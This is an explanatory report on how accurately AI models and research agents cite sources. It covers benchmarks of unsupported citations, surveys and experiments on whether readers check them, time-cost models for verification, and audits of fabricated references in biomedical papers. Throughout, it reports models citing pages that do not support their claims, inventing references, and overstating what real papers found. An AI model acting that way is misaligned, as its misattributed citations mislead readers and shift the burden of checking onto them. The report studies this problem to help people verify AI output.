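In medicine, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, which uses a judge model to test whether the web sources cited in an answer support its statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that the sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

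Whether such a figure counts responses or statements matters a great deal, because one unsupported statement fails a whole response. If each statement had a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with six statements would be fully supported only 53% of the time. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites the 50% to 90% range as a share of statements, which makes the models look much worse than they were.

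Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results into 98,020 single claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and, as far as the software could retrieve their text, didn't address another 7.0%. The summaries did far better than the deep research agents in the PwC test, but the task is easier, since the summaries are short and the model writes them from pages it has just retrieved. The scoring is also more lenient. A sentence with four facts, one of them unsupported, counts as one failure in four here but as a complete failure under Fact Check. They also found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim, so readers can't safely skip checking the citations to reputable sites.

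Wiki Education, which runs programs for new Wikipedia editors, checked articles from its programs with Pangram, an AI-text detector. Its post *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 articles, and that about half of the staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing them. Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist, according to a summary by Takapapatapaka, a user of the forum Lemmy. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they contained a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant source that didn't include the information.

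In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. Wiki Education points out that a reader can't tell whether such a sentence is true, because the information isn't in the cited source. Its staff spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the editors had probably spent writing them. The organization has since added an exercise, described in *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, in which new editors take text that Pangram flagged and try to verify it against the cited source.

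### Models released since mid-2026

Few tests of the newest agents check the cited pages. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSearch*, tested 12 agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and the best scored 63.4%. But a judge model graded the reports against requirements that experts had written so that it didn't need to browse the web. A report could state the right figure, cite a page that doesn't contain it, and still get credit for the figure. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

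Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. Software confirmed that the quotes were genuine, and a judge model, given no other context, then decided whether they supported the claims. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

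Opus 5's quotes supported at least part of nearly every claim. When they fell short, they typically left out some detail that the claim included. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%, so the model had usually written something the guidelines support but quoted too little of them. This is a milder fault than citing the wrong paper, but the reader still has to go back to the guideline to find the rest of the support.

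The newest models also exaggerate what real papers have done. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions from newly accepted papers the models couldn't have seen. In one answer, GPT-6 Sol said researchers had "substantially" covered a question about predicting what personal information people will share. The paper it cited had tested different privacy settings and used much more of each user's history.

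Across the 40 questions, the systems claimed 43 times that a cited paper answered the question or came very close. A separate check of the papers found 34 of those claims wrong. When Zyskind asked the models to check the cited papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34. On a second set of questions, which Zyskind made by altering ones that published papers had answered, the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. The models could usually detect that a paper didn't support a claim when asked to check it, but they still made such claims when writing ordinary answers.

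## Whether readers notice bad citations

Most people who use AI assistants say they check the answers at least sometimes, but researchers who record what readers do find that most citations go unopened. Experts miss bad citations too. Reviewers at a leading AI conference let through 100 fabricated references, two of which still contained placeholder text.

### What people say they do

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. The survey included an open question about whether people check the results they get from AI, and if so why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 13% said they always do. Only 25% described comparing the answer with another source, such as a web search or the links the AI had supplied. The question covered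 AI output in general, so rereading a draft for typos also counts as checking.

Not knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be the main reason people don't check, since 70% of the full sample said it makes them at least sometimes. Those who don't check mostly said that they trusted the AI or that checking took effort. Some had checked at first and stopped once the answers seemed reliable. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Others use AI only for things that don't matter much, which can be a sensible reason not to check.

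About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for something suspicious may miss errors that are hard to spot, which would include a neat citation to the wrong paper.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 regular AI users in the US in the same month. They found that 94.7% verify answers some but not all of the time, 3.9% never do, and only 1.4% always do, compared with 13% in the other survey. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. "I always check" is easy to write in an open answer, whereas Warren and colleagues asked how often people take each of seven specific steps, such as reviewing the sources the AI provides.

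Bad experiences may make people more careful. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among those who had encountered unreliable or poorly evidenced answers, 91.5% said they verify what the AI tells them, compared with 80.8% of the rest. Causation could also run the other way, because people who check will find more errors.

Academic researchers report stricter habits. Xu and colleagues, who ran the GHOSTCITE benchmark, also surveyed 94 researchers, mostly in computer science. Of the 75 who use AI tools, 86.7% said they always verify AI-generated references, even ones that look perfect. But 41.5% of all 94 had at some point pasted a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking it. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that respondents overstate how careful they are.

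That may be true, but the two answers don't contradict each other. The BibTeX question was whether people had *ever* done this, and only 13.8% said they do it often. It also wasn't about AI. Someone who copies an entry from Google Scholar without reading it through would have to answer yes, but could still check every reference from ChatGPT.

The survey also suggests that people check whether a paper exists more often than they check whether it supports their claim. Only 57% of those who answered said they always confirm that a paper contains the claim they cite it for.

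### What people do

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built a website where 303 people each asked ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the site cut them to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some groups saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

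Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. Even that overstates how carefully they checked, because moving the mouse over the citation number until the web address appeared counted as a check. More than half of the people who saw citations (114 of 197) never did this.

Citations raised people's trust in answers, and five raised it no more than one. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. This increase disappeared when people checked the citations. Answers with random citations that someone had checked had an average trust score of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Irrelevant citations therefore seem to raise trust only when people don't check them, though the number of checked answers was small.

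People also gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues explain this with a theory that treats trust as the absence of monitoring. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch the repair. The data can't show whether distrust led people to check or checking lowered their trust. If the theory is right, readers will be least likely to check citations in convincing answers, which will make misattributed ones harder to catch.

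A smaller study found similar behavior with commercial assistants. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine systems and judge the accuracy of the answers, with no instructions about references. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates for references, at about 22% and 12%.

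Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. Twelve students are too few to rank the nine systems. The low rates are still notable because these students were asked to judge accuracy, and most readers are not.

### Whether sources protect people from wrong answers

The best evidence on how sources affect people's decisions comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In the preregistered main experiment, 308 US adults answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The response included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

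The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI:

| The AI's answer came with | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, but by only six when the AI also gave an explanation, as the assistants people use normally do. Even in the best condition, more than two-thirds of participants agreed with the wrong answer.

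Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and participants opened at least one in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked on a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who saw sources but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources. People who clicked also took about twice as long, 2.1 minutes per question instead of 1.1. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from careful people clicking more.

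The 37.0% figure also means that people who had opened a real, relevant page still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. Evidently, people who open a source don't always finish checking whether it supports the answer. Some may have opened one of the three pages, failed to find the relevant sentence and given up.

Sources also made people more confident in their answers when the AI was wrong. When the AI gave no explanation, adding sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. All the sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could find the right answer. A fabricated citation may raise confidence just as much without giving the reader a way to correct the mistake. Kim and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. The closest evidence for it comes from the experiment by Ding and colleagues, which included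 random citations.

An earlier part of the same project suggests why surveys and logs disagree. Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to use ChatGPT while thinking aloud in front of a researcher. Participants clicked on sources at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The tasks differed in other ways too, but people may well check sources more when someone is watching.

Readers also have trouble judging an answer's accuracy from its text alone. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a single chatbot answer and asked how accurate it was on a scale from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. One of the incorrect answers gave a starting dose five times too high for a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included source icons that participants couldn't open, and these made no significant difference to the ratings.

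### When experts review papers

Hallucinated references can pass expert peer review. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, reported 100 of them in papers that the AI conference NeurIPS had accepted for 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyzed these references, which appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. Three to five experts had reviewed each one of these papers. Two of the references contained obvious placeholder text, "Firstname Lastname" and "URL or arXiv ID to be updated".

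According to the summary by Rao and Callison-Burch, all 100 references were wrong in several details, so anyone who looked one up would probably have noticed a problem. Ansari concludes that reviewers at such conferences don't routinely check citations.

This case shows that several experts can read a paper without noticing even a crude fake. It can't show how often reviewers miss fabricated references, because all 100 came from published papers, and the count leaves out any that were removed after a reviewer caught them.

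Xu and colleagues surveyed 30 reviewers. Seven said they check the reference list carefully, 18 skim it and five don't look at it. Only two often click on a reference's link to see whether the paper exists. When they do look at references, 28 of the 30 look for important related work that the authors left out, while about ten look for papers that don't exist. Most had never suspected that a submission contained a fake reference.

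In 12 interviews for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers why they check or skip citations. Reviewers described checking the citations behind a paper's main comparisons or its claim to be new, and skipping those in the background sections. Some regarded accuracy as the authors' responsibility. One opened references mainly to learn something. Another said that a reviewer who doesn't know the field well can't verify 90% of the citations.

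Fang and colleagues then surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience. The most common obstacles were:

- lack of time (87.7%)
- difficulty finding the exact statement in the cited source (63.1%)
- the mental effort involved (47.3%)
- unfamiliarity with the subject (43.3%)
- no access to the cited paper (40.4%)

Conferences give reviewers little guidance on verifying citations. Of the 188 survey respondents who read the reviewer guidelines, 95 had seen nothing about it and only 14 had seen detailed instructions. Fewer than 5% of invited researchers completed the survey. Those who did probably care more than average about citations, so other reviewers may check them even less.

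35.5% of the respondents wanted a tool to help them find the supporting passage, and only 7.4% wanted one to confirm that the source exists. They seem to find it harder to check that a source supports a claim than to check that it exists.

Experts also missed misattributed citations long before AI assistants. Fang and colleagues describe a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. A 2017 analysis by Leung and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

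### Which warning signs still work

Readers who don't open a source have to judge it by appearances. Most of the signs they might use are weak:

| Sign | Does it help? |
|---|---|
| The answer has citations | No. Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised trust. |
| The journal is real | No. In early tests that Rao and colleagues summarize, fabricated references always named real journals. |
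| The reference includes a link | No. In the same tests, fabricated references had links more often than real ones. |
| There are many citations | No. Systems that cite more don't cite more accurately. |
| The claim looks wrong | Sometimes, if the reader knows the subject. |
| The answer contradicts itself | Sometimes, but many readers miss it. |
| The link or identifier doesn't work | Partly. The paper may still exist. |
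| The reference contains placeholder text | Yes, but this is rare. It appeared in two of the 100 NeurIPS references. |

Links can mislead readers who see them as evidence of research. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link makes it seem as if the AI "actually went in and did research". The same person had followed AI-supplied links to websites that didn't exist.

Contradictions are a more useful sign. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a few of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two-thirds, then listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. A contradiction also reveals a problem with the answer,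 which may have nothing to do with the citation.

Researchers disagree about what a broken link means. Of the 75 AI users Xu and colleagues asked, 45 said they assume the paper exists and look for it by hand, while 24 assume it is invented and discard it. Rao and Callison-Burch report that in earlier studies the title was the most accurate part of a real reference and the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, was the least accurate. In one set of medical references that Rao and colleagues describe, only 16% to 20% of the real ones had a correct DOI. Searching for the title is a better test than checking the DOI, because a reader who discards every reference with a bad DOI will lose many real papers.

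Asking the assistant again gives mixed results. Naser's audit showed that real titles come back more often than invented ones, but Rao and colleagues describe an early case in which ChatGPT repeated its fabricated titles. The years and identifiers changed each time, so readers should compare those details too. Asking several models is safer. In Naser's data, 95.6% of the works that three or more models cited were real.

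The text of a reference may contain other clues. Naser trained a simple classifier to separate hallucinated references (many of them real papers with wrong details) from verified ones using only their wording and format. It scored 0.876, where guessing would score 0.5, and 0.834 on references from models not represented in its training data. People may not notice the patterns the classifier used.

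These signs are even less useful for misattributed citations, because the reference itself can be entirely correct.

### A missing experiment

Few studies seem to have tested whether people can tell real references from invented ones, and none of the studies above did. Kim and colleagues used only real, relevant sources. Ding and colleagues used random citations that led to real pages on the wrong subject. The surveys rely on self-reports, and the NeurIPS case includes only the references that got through peer review.

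There is therefore no good estimate of how many fabricated references a careful reader would spot by eye, or how often the same reader would suspect a sound one. False suspicions matter too, because each one leads to an unnecessary search. A useful experiment would mix sound, fabricated and misattributed citations in realistic proportions and let participants search as they normally would. It would also record how long each check took, because a reader who catches every error but spends an hour on each citation still loses too much time.

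## How long it takes to check a citation

Published timings of a complete citation check are hard to find, so any estimate relies on assumptions. Under the assumptions below, the charity's analyst needs three and a half hours to check 40 citations, and two-thirds of that time is spent on citations that turn out to be sound. Researchers have timed parts of the check, mostly the last, when the source is already on the screen. Showing people the exact passage cut the time for that step by 40% or more in one experiment, but some other shortcuts made people miss more errors.

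### From the title to the passage

The reader usually starts by pasting the title into a search engine. If the work exists under that title, it tends to appear among the first results. The reader then opens the work, which may be behind a paywall, and looks for the part that bears on the claim. Searching for a number or a name often finds it. If the assistant has paraphrased a long report, there may be no phrase to search for, and the reader has to go through the likely sections.

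The first search for a fabricated citation finds nothing, but this is only weak evidence that the work doesn't exist. The search engine may not have indexed it, or the citation may give the wrong title for a real paper. So the reader tries the authors and year, then a registry such as Crossref, then the journal's website, then perhaps the supposed author's list of publications. Each failure makes it less likely that the work exists. The closest thing to proof is a journal issue's contents page that doesn't list the paper, as happened with the paper wrongly credited to Katherine Keyes, but reports and web pages have no such list. Since no paper will turn up to end the search, the reader has to decide when to give up.

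Software also takes longer to check fabricated references. *CiteCheck* (2026), which describes a program for detecting them, reports an average lookup time of 13.0 seconds for fabricated references and 6.3 seconds for exact matches. The program usually finds a real paper in one of the first databases it tries, but it often has to try all of them when the reference is fabricated.

Checking whether a source supports a claim can take a long time for a similar reason. A reader who finds a supporting passage can stop there, but if the source doesn't support the claim, the reader has to keep going until it seems safe to conclude that no passage does.

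### Three and a half hours for 40 citations

Suppose the analyst takes five minutes to find and read a real source, and ten minutes to give up on an invented one. Both numbers are assumptions. The charity's report cites 38 real sources and two invented ones, so checking them all takes:

38 × 5 + 2 × 10 = 210 minutes

The 28 sound citations take 140 of the 210 minutes, the ten misattributed ones take 50, and the two fabricated ones take 20. The analyst finds 12 bad citations, an average of 17.5 minutes of checking for each one found.

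If a better agent made half as many errors, a full check would still take 205 minutes, but the time spent per bad citation found would rise from 17.5 to about 34 minutes.

The total depends mostly on how long it takes to check a real source. If each real source took 15 minutes instead of five, checking the 40 citations would take 590 minutes, or nearly ten hours. Doubling the time for each invented source would add only 20 minutes.

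### When a check is worth the time

Whether to check a citation depends on three quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the citation is bad
- *L*, the minutes lost if a bad citation gets through
- *t*, the minutes it takes to check

Checking a citation takes *t* minutes. A reader who skips the check loses *L* minutes if the citation is bad and no time if it is sound, for an average loss of *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the citation is bad. Checking therefore saves time on average if *p* × *L* > *t*.

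Suppose a check takes five minutes and an undetected error costs an hour to put right. At a 30% error rate, skipping the check costs 18 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. At 2%, skipping costs 1.2 minutes on average, so it isn't. The two options break even at 5/60, or 8.3%. This threshold moves a lot with the stakes:

| Time lost if an error gets through | Check if the error rate is above |
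|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 8.3% |
| 10 hours | 0.8% |
| 40 hours | 0.2% |

The rule assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only half, the threshold doubles, to 17% when an error wastes an hour. Missed errors are a realistic worry, since most people who opened a source in the experiment by Kim and colleagues still accepted the AI's wrong answer.

Readers can use the same arithmetic to choose which check to do. In Jeong's test of biomedical agents, only 0.7% of citations were dead ends, while about 16% were misattributed. Suppose checking only that a paper exists takes one minute if it is real and ten if it is invented. For those agents, this check saves time only if an invented citation would waste more than about two and a half hours. The full five-minute check catches far more errors, and saves time if an error would waste more than about half an hour. For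 a model that cites from memory and invents half its references, the existence check saves time if an error would waste more than 11 minutes.

Readers can also drop a claim instead of checking it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can trust an AI's answer, verify it or ignore it. In the model, verifying is the best choice only for moderately reliable answers, because very unreliable ones aren't worth the effort and very reliable ones don't need it. As verifying takes more effort, the range of answers worth verifying shrinks, until readers only trust or ignore them.

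People seem to follow roughly this rule without calculating it. Participants interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time and when the AI had repeatedly been right. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

### Why better models can mean less checking

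As models improve, *p* falls. Once it drops below the threshold, a reader who follows the rule stops checking and misses every remaining error.

Suppose a report has 40 citations, each takes five minutes to check, and each missed error wastes an hour. If 10% of the citations are bad, a reader trying to save time checks them all and catches all four bad ones, because checking takes about 200 minutes and missing four errors would waste 240. If a better model gets only 5% wrong, the reader checks none, because missing two errors wastes only 120 minutes. The reader loses less time with the better model, but the finished work contains two bad citations instead of none.

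Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, develops a more detailed model, in which the worker also decides how long to check. The chance of finding an error that is there rises with the checking time *V*, as 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Let *q* be the draft's error rate, *c* the cost of an error that gets through and *R* the cost of repairing one that the worker catches. The worker should check only if *q* is above a threshold:

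q† = κ / (c − R)

The threshold q† is the earlier *t*/*L*, adjusted for repair time. Above it, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†). In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it is missed, so the threshold is about 0.85%.

As long as the error rate stays above the threshold, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error however good the model is, because the worker responds to a better model by checking for less time. A tenfold fall in the error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. Making errors quicker to find does improve accuracy, because it lowers the threshold.

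A worker who underestimates the model's error rate by a factor of ten can appear to save 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. Overestimating the rate by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes. A reader who is unsure how reliable an assistant is should therefore lean towards checking.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, so the results may not carry over to people. The reviewer checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if the error rate was above 4.5% (27 minutes divided by 600). The reviewer checked almost nothing below roughly that rate and almost everything above it. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer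 figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical model of workers who delegate tasks to AI, also finds that abrupt switches are typical when checking takes a lot of time or effort.

Readers rarely know how often an assistant's citations are wrong, and finding out takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 8.3%, a reader must check 35 citations in a row and find none wrong. At five minutes each, that takes almost three hours. Reaching the same confidence for Lijo's threshold of 0.85% takes 352 drafts in a row without an error.

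A reader who stops checking also stops learning whether the assistant is still reliable. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes theoretical work by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough. It also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that incentivizing people to stay vigilant can become harder as AI becomes more reliable.

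### How good the five-minute assumption is

Some published estimates are much higher than five minutes per citation, but they aren't measurements. Janse van Rensburg (2025), in *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, states that verifying the 200 citations in a doctoral thesis can take a supervisor "weeks or months". Checking them at five minutes each would take about 17 hours. One 40-hour week would allow 12 minutes per citation, and four such weeks would allow 48 minutes.

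The same paper implies a much lower figure. It reports that an AI system audited a thesis with 916 references in 90 minutes, and that AI reduces audit time by 95% to 98%. If both are right, a person would need 30 to 75 hours for that thesis, or about two to five minutes per reference. These figures don't support the paper's claim that a manual audit takes months, but nobody timed the manual audit, so the lower estimate is unconfirmed too.

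Better evidence comes from a related task, checking data that an AI has extracted from papers. In *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets*, Bölücü, Irons and colleagues (2026) logged how long scientists took to do this. Across four projects, in fields from agriculture to medical manufacturing, the averages ranged from 3 to 13 minutes per paper. Scientists didn't reliably get faster with practice. Between the first and last rounds of the trial phase, the average time fell sharply in two projects and rose in the other two.

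This resembles a support check, because the scientists compared what the AI had written with the original paper. But they already had the papers, knew the subject, and had software that could show them relevant paragraphs. However, they often checked several values per paper and corrected the wrong ones, which a reader checking a single claim doesn't have to do. If the 38 real sources were checked at the scientists' fastest and slowest average times, the charity's total would be between 134 and 514 minutes, or roughly two to nine hours. Five minutes is a reasonable assumption, but the true figure could easily be twice as high for technical sources.

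### Showing the exact passage

Reviewers surveyed by Fang and colleagues often had trouble finding the exact statement in a source. An assistant can make this much easier by pointing to the passage.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) tests a system that selects source passages, then writes each sentence from them and attaches them as evidence. Annotators took 22 seconds to judge whether a sentence in a summary was fully supported, compared with 47 seconds for a system that cited whole documents. For long answers, the time fell from 59 seconds to 35. The cited text for those answers was about 45 times shorter, but the time fell by only 41%, so annotators probably spent much of the remaining time judging whether the passage supported the sentence.

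Short passages can also leave out too much. The share of fully supported sentences fell from 89.3% to 79.9% in the summaries, although it rose from 87.6% to 94.4% in the long answers. The missing details were often close to the cited passage, so a reader would have to open the document to find them.

The wording of an answer also affects how long its citations take to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), 31 annotators checked cited sentences in answers to 480 questions. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than direct quotations, even though the system had instructions to keep the same information. Sentences from a system that wrote its answer first and looked for citations afterwards took three times as long as quotations, but they also had about three citations each instead of one.

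In a 2024 test, Google's Gemini gave only one citation per cited sentence, but its sentences still took longer to check than those from the researchers' own systems. Its citations fully supported just 15% of its sentences, so the annotators may have spent the extra time looking for support that wasn't there. The annotators also found answers made of quotations less useful than answers that condensed and reworded the sources.

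### Faster checks that miss more errors

A faster check is only an improvement if people still catch the errors. Three experiments measured both.

In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked 60 people to look for errors in AI-written summaries of basketball games. In some summaries, hovering over a number showed its source in the table of statistics. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) gave 63 students up to two minutes to judge each AI answer to a maths or reading question. For some students, the AI had highlighted the facts it used in both the question and its answer.

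In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims that other people had written to be misleading were true. Some participants got ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, totaling nearly 1,900 words. Others got a short explanation generated by ChatGPT from the same paragraphs, with a verdict on whether the claim was true.

| Experiment | What people got | Time per item | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
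|---|---|---|---|
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Links to the source data | 20% less | No difference |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Highlighted facts | 47 seconds, down from 62 | 55%, down from 72% |
| Si and colleagues | An AI explanation instead of paragraphs | 1.0 minutes, down from 2.5 | 35%, down from 54% |

The links saved time without making people miss more errors, perhaps because they led straight to the original data. The highlights showed what the AI had used, which could make a wrong answer look well founded. The explanations let people skip the sources. The tasks differ too much to be sure this explains the results, and none of them involved finding a source.

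Lijo proposes weighing the time saved against the errors missed by dividing the first by the second. The highlights saved 15 seconds per answer. If 30% of answers are wrong, students using them also miss about five more errors per 100 answers, so the highlights save time overall only if each missed error wastes less than about five minutes. If 2% of answers are wrong, the break-even point rises to about 72 minutes. This calculation doesn't count the benefit that students with highlights wrongly rejected fewer correct answers (16% instead of 21%).

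Overall accuracy was 74% with explanations and 73% with paragraphs. The explanations look better on average than in the table because ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. Based on the accuracy Si and colleagues report for right and wrong explanations, the paragraphs would give better results if ChatGPT were right less than about 70% of the time.

People given both the paragraphs and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and were right 43% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong, compared with 54% for people given only the paragraphs. With 16 people per group, that difference could be chance, but there was no sign that the explanation helped in those cases. To help readers check a citation, an assistant would do better to show them the passage than to explain why it supports the claim.

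Citations that point to exact passages could save the charity's analyst over an hour. Suppose the analyst spends one of the five minutes for each real source finding the document and the other four finding and reading the passage. If a direct pointer halves those four minutes, the total falls from 210 minutes to 134. The two invented citations would still take ten minutes each.

### What workplace surveys count

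Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* gives broader figures on the time employees spend fixing AI output. It reports that this rework offsets 37% of the time they save with AI and takes each employee about a week and a half per year. The rework includes rewriting, fact-checking and correcting errors, according to Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026).

These figures come from a company that sells workplace software and are based on employees' own reports. They cover all AI output and don't separate citations from other problems, such as a badly worded email. A week and a half is about 60 hours, so even a small share of it spent on citations would add up across a large company, but we can't estimate that share from the survey.

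Surveys like this can also make careless work look efficient. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write the same brief, which would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skips the checks and finishes in six. In a survey, the second analyst would report saving more time and doing no rework. The extra 28 minutes are a real saving only if the two wrong figures take less than 14 minutes each to deal with later.

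### Every reader pays again

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that science has long relied on the effort of writing a paper to filter out careless work. AI has made plausible papers easy to produce without making them correspondingly easy to check. An author writes a paper once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to repeat the work of checking it.

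An agent can write the charity's report with little human effort, but if five people rely on it and each checks all 40 citations, they spend 17.5 hours in total.

Ma doubts that better AI will fix this by itself, since people can still use unreliable systems to produce plausible work, and each complex claim needs its own check. The second reason is debatable because it depends on how good automatic checkers become. The timed experiments also show that presentation alone can make checking less work.

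Ma proposes something similar. Authors would publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper, listing its claims, evidence and assumptions and showing how they connect. Readers could then check one part at a time. Preparing a blueprint takes expert effort, but the author does it once and every later reader benefits.

The first of the five people to check the charity's report could record the passage that supports each citation, which would save the other four from searching for it. They would still need to read the passages themselves, because if everyone relied on the first person's verdict, a single mistake would mislead all five.

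## Who pays for the citations nobody checked

When authors don't check their citations, the people who rely on their work have to, including other scientists, librarians, opposing lawyers and judges. Few of them record how long it takes, but lawyers do because they bill for their time. Judges sometimes order whoever filed the fake citations to pay the bill. In one US case, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay $80,000 in fees.

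### Two counts of invented references

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) audited 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a US archive of journal articles. The audit had four steps:

1. The researchers kept only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main index of biomedical papers. This left 97.1 million of 125.6 million references.
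2. Software compared each reference with the record its identifier pointed to, and flagged mismatches.
3. Simple rules removed references that the software had misread. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed those that only shortened or garbled a real title.
4. Software searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated.

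Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the detection system's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. The researchers didn't measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

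Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger number in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three archives of preprints (papers posted before peer review).

A title search always misses some real works, because the software misreads the title or the databases don't list the work. The share of references that failed the search was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as ordinary error and count only the excess as hallucinated, without trying to decide whether any particular reference was invented.

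By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If those trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, whose count was apparently scaled up from the 10% sample, so the yearly figure depends heavily on the PubMed Central rate.

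### Why the two counts differ

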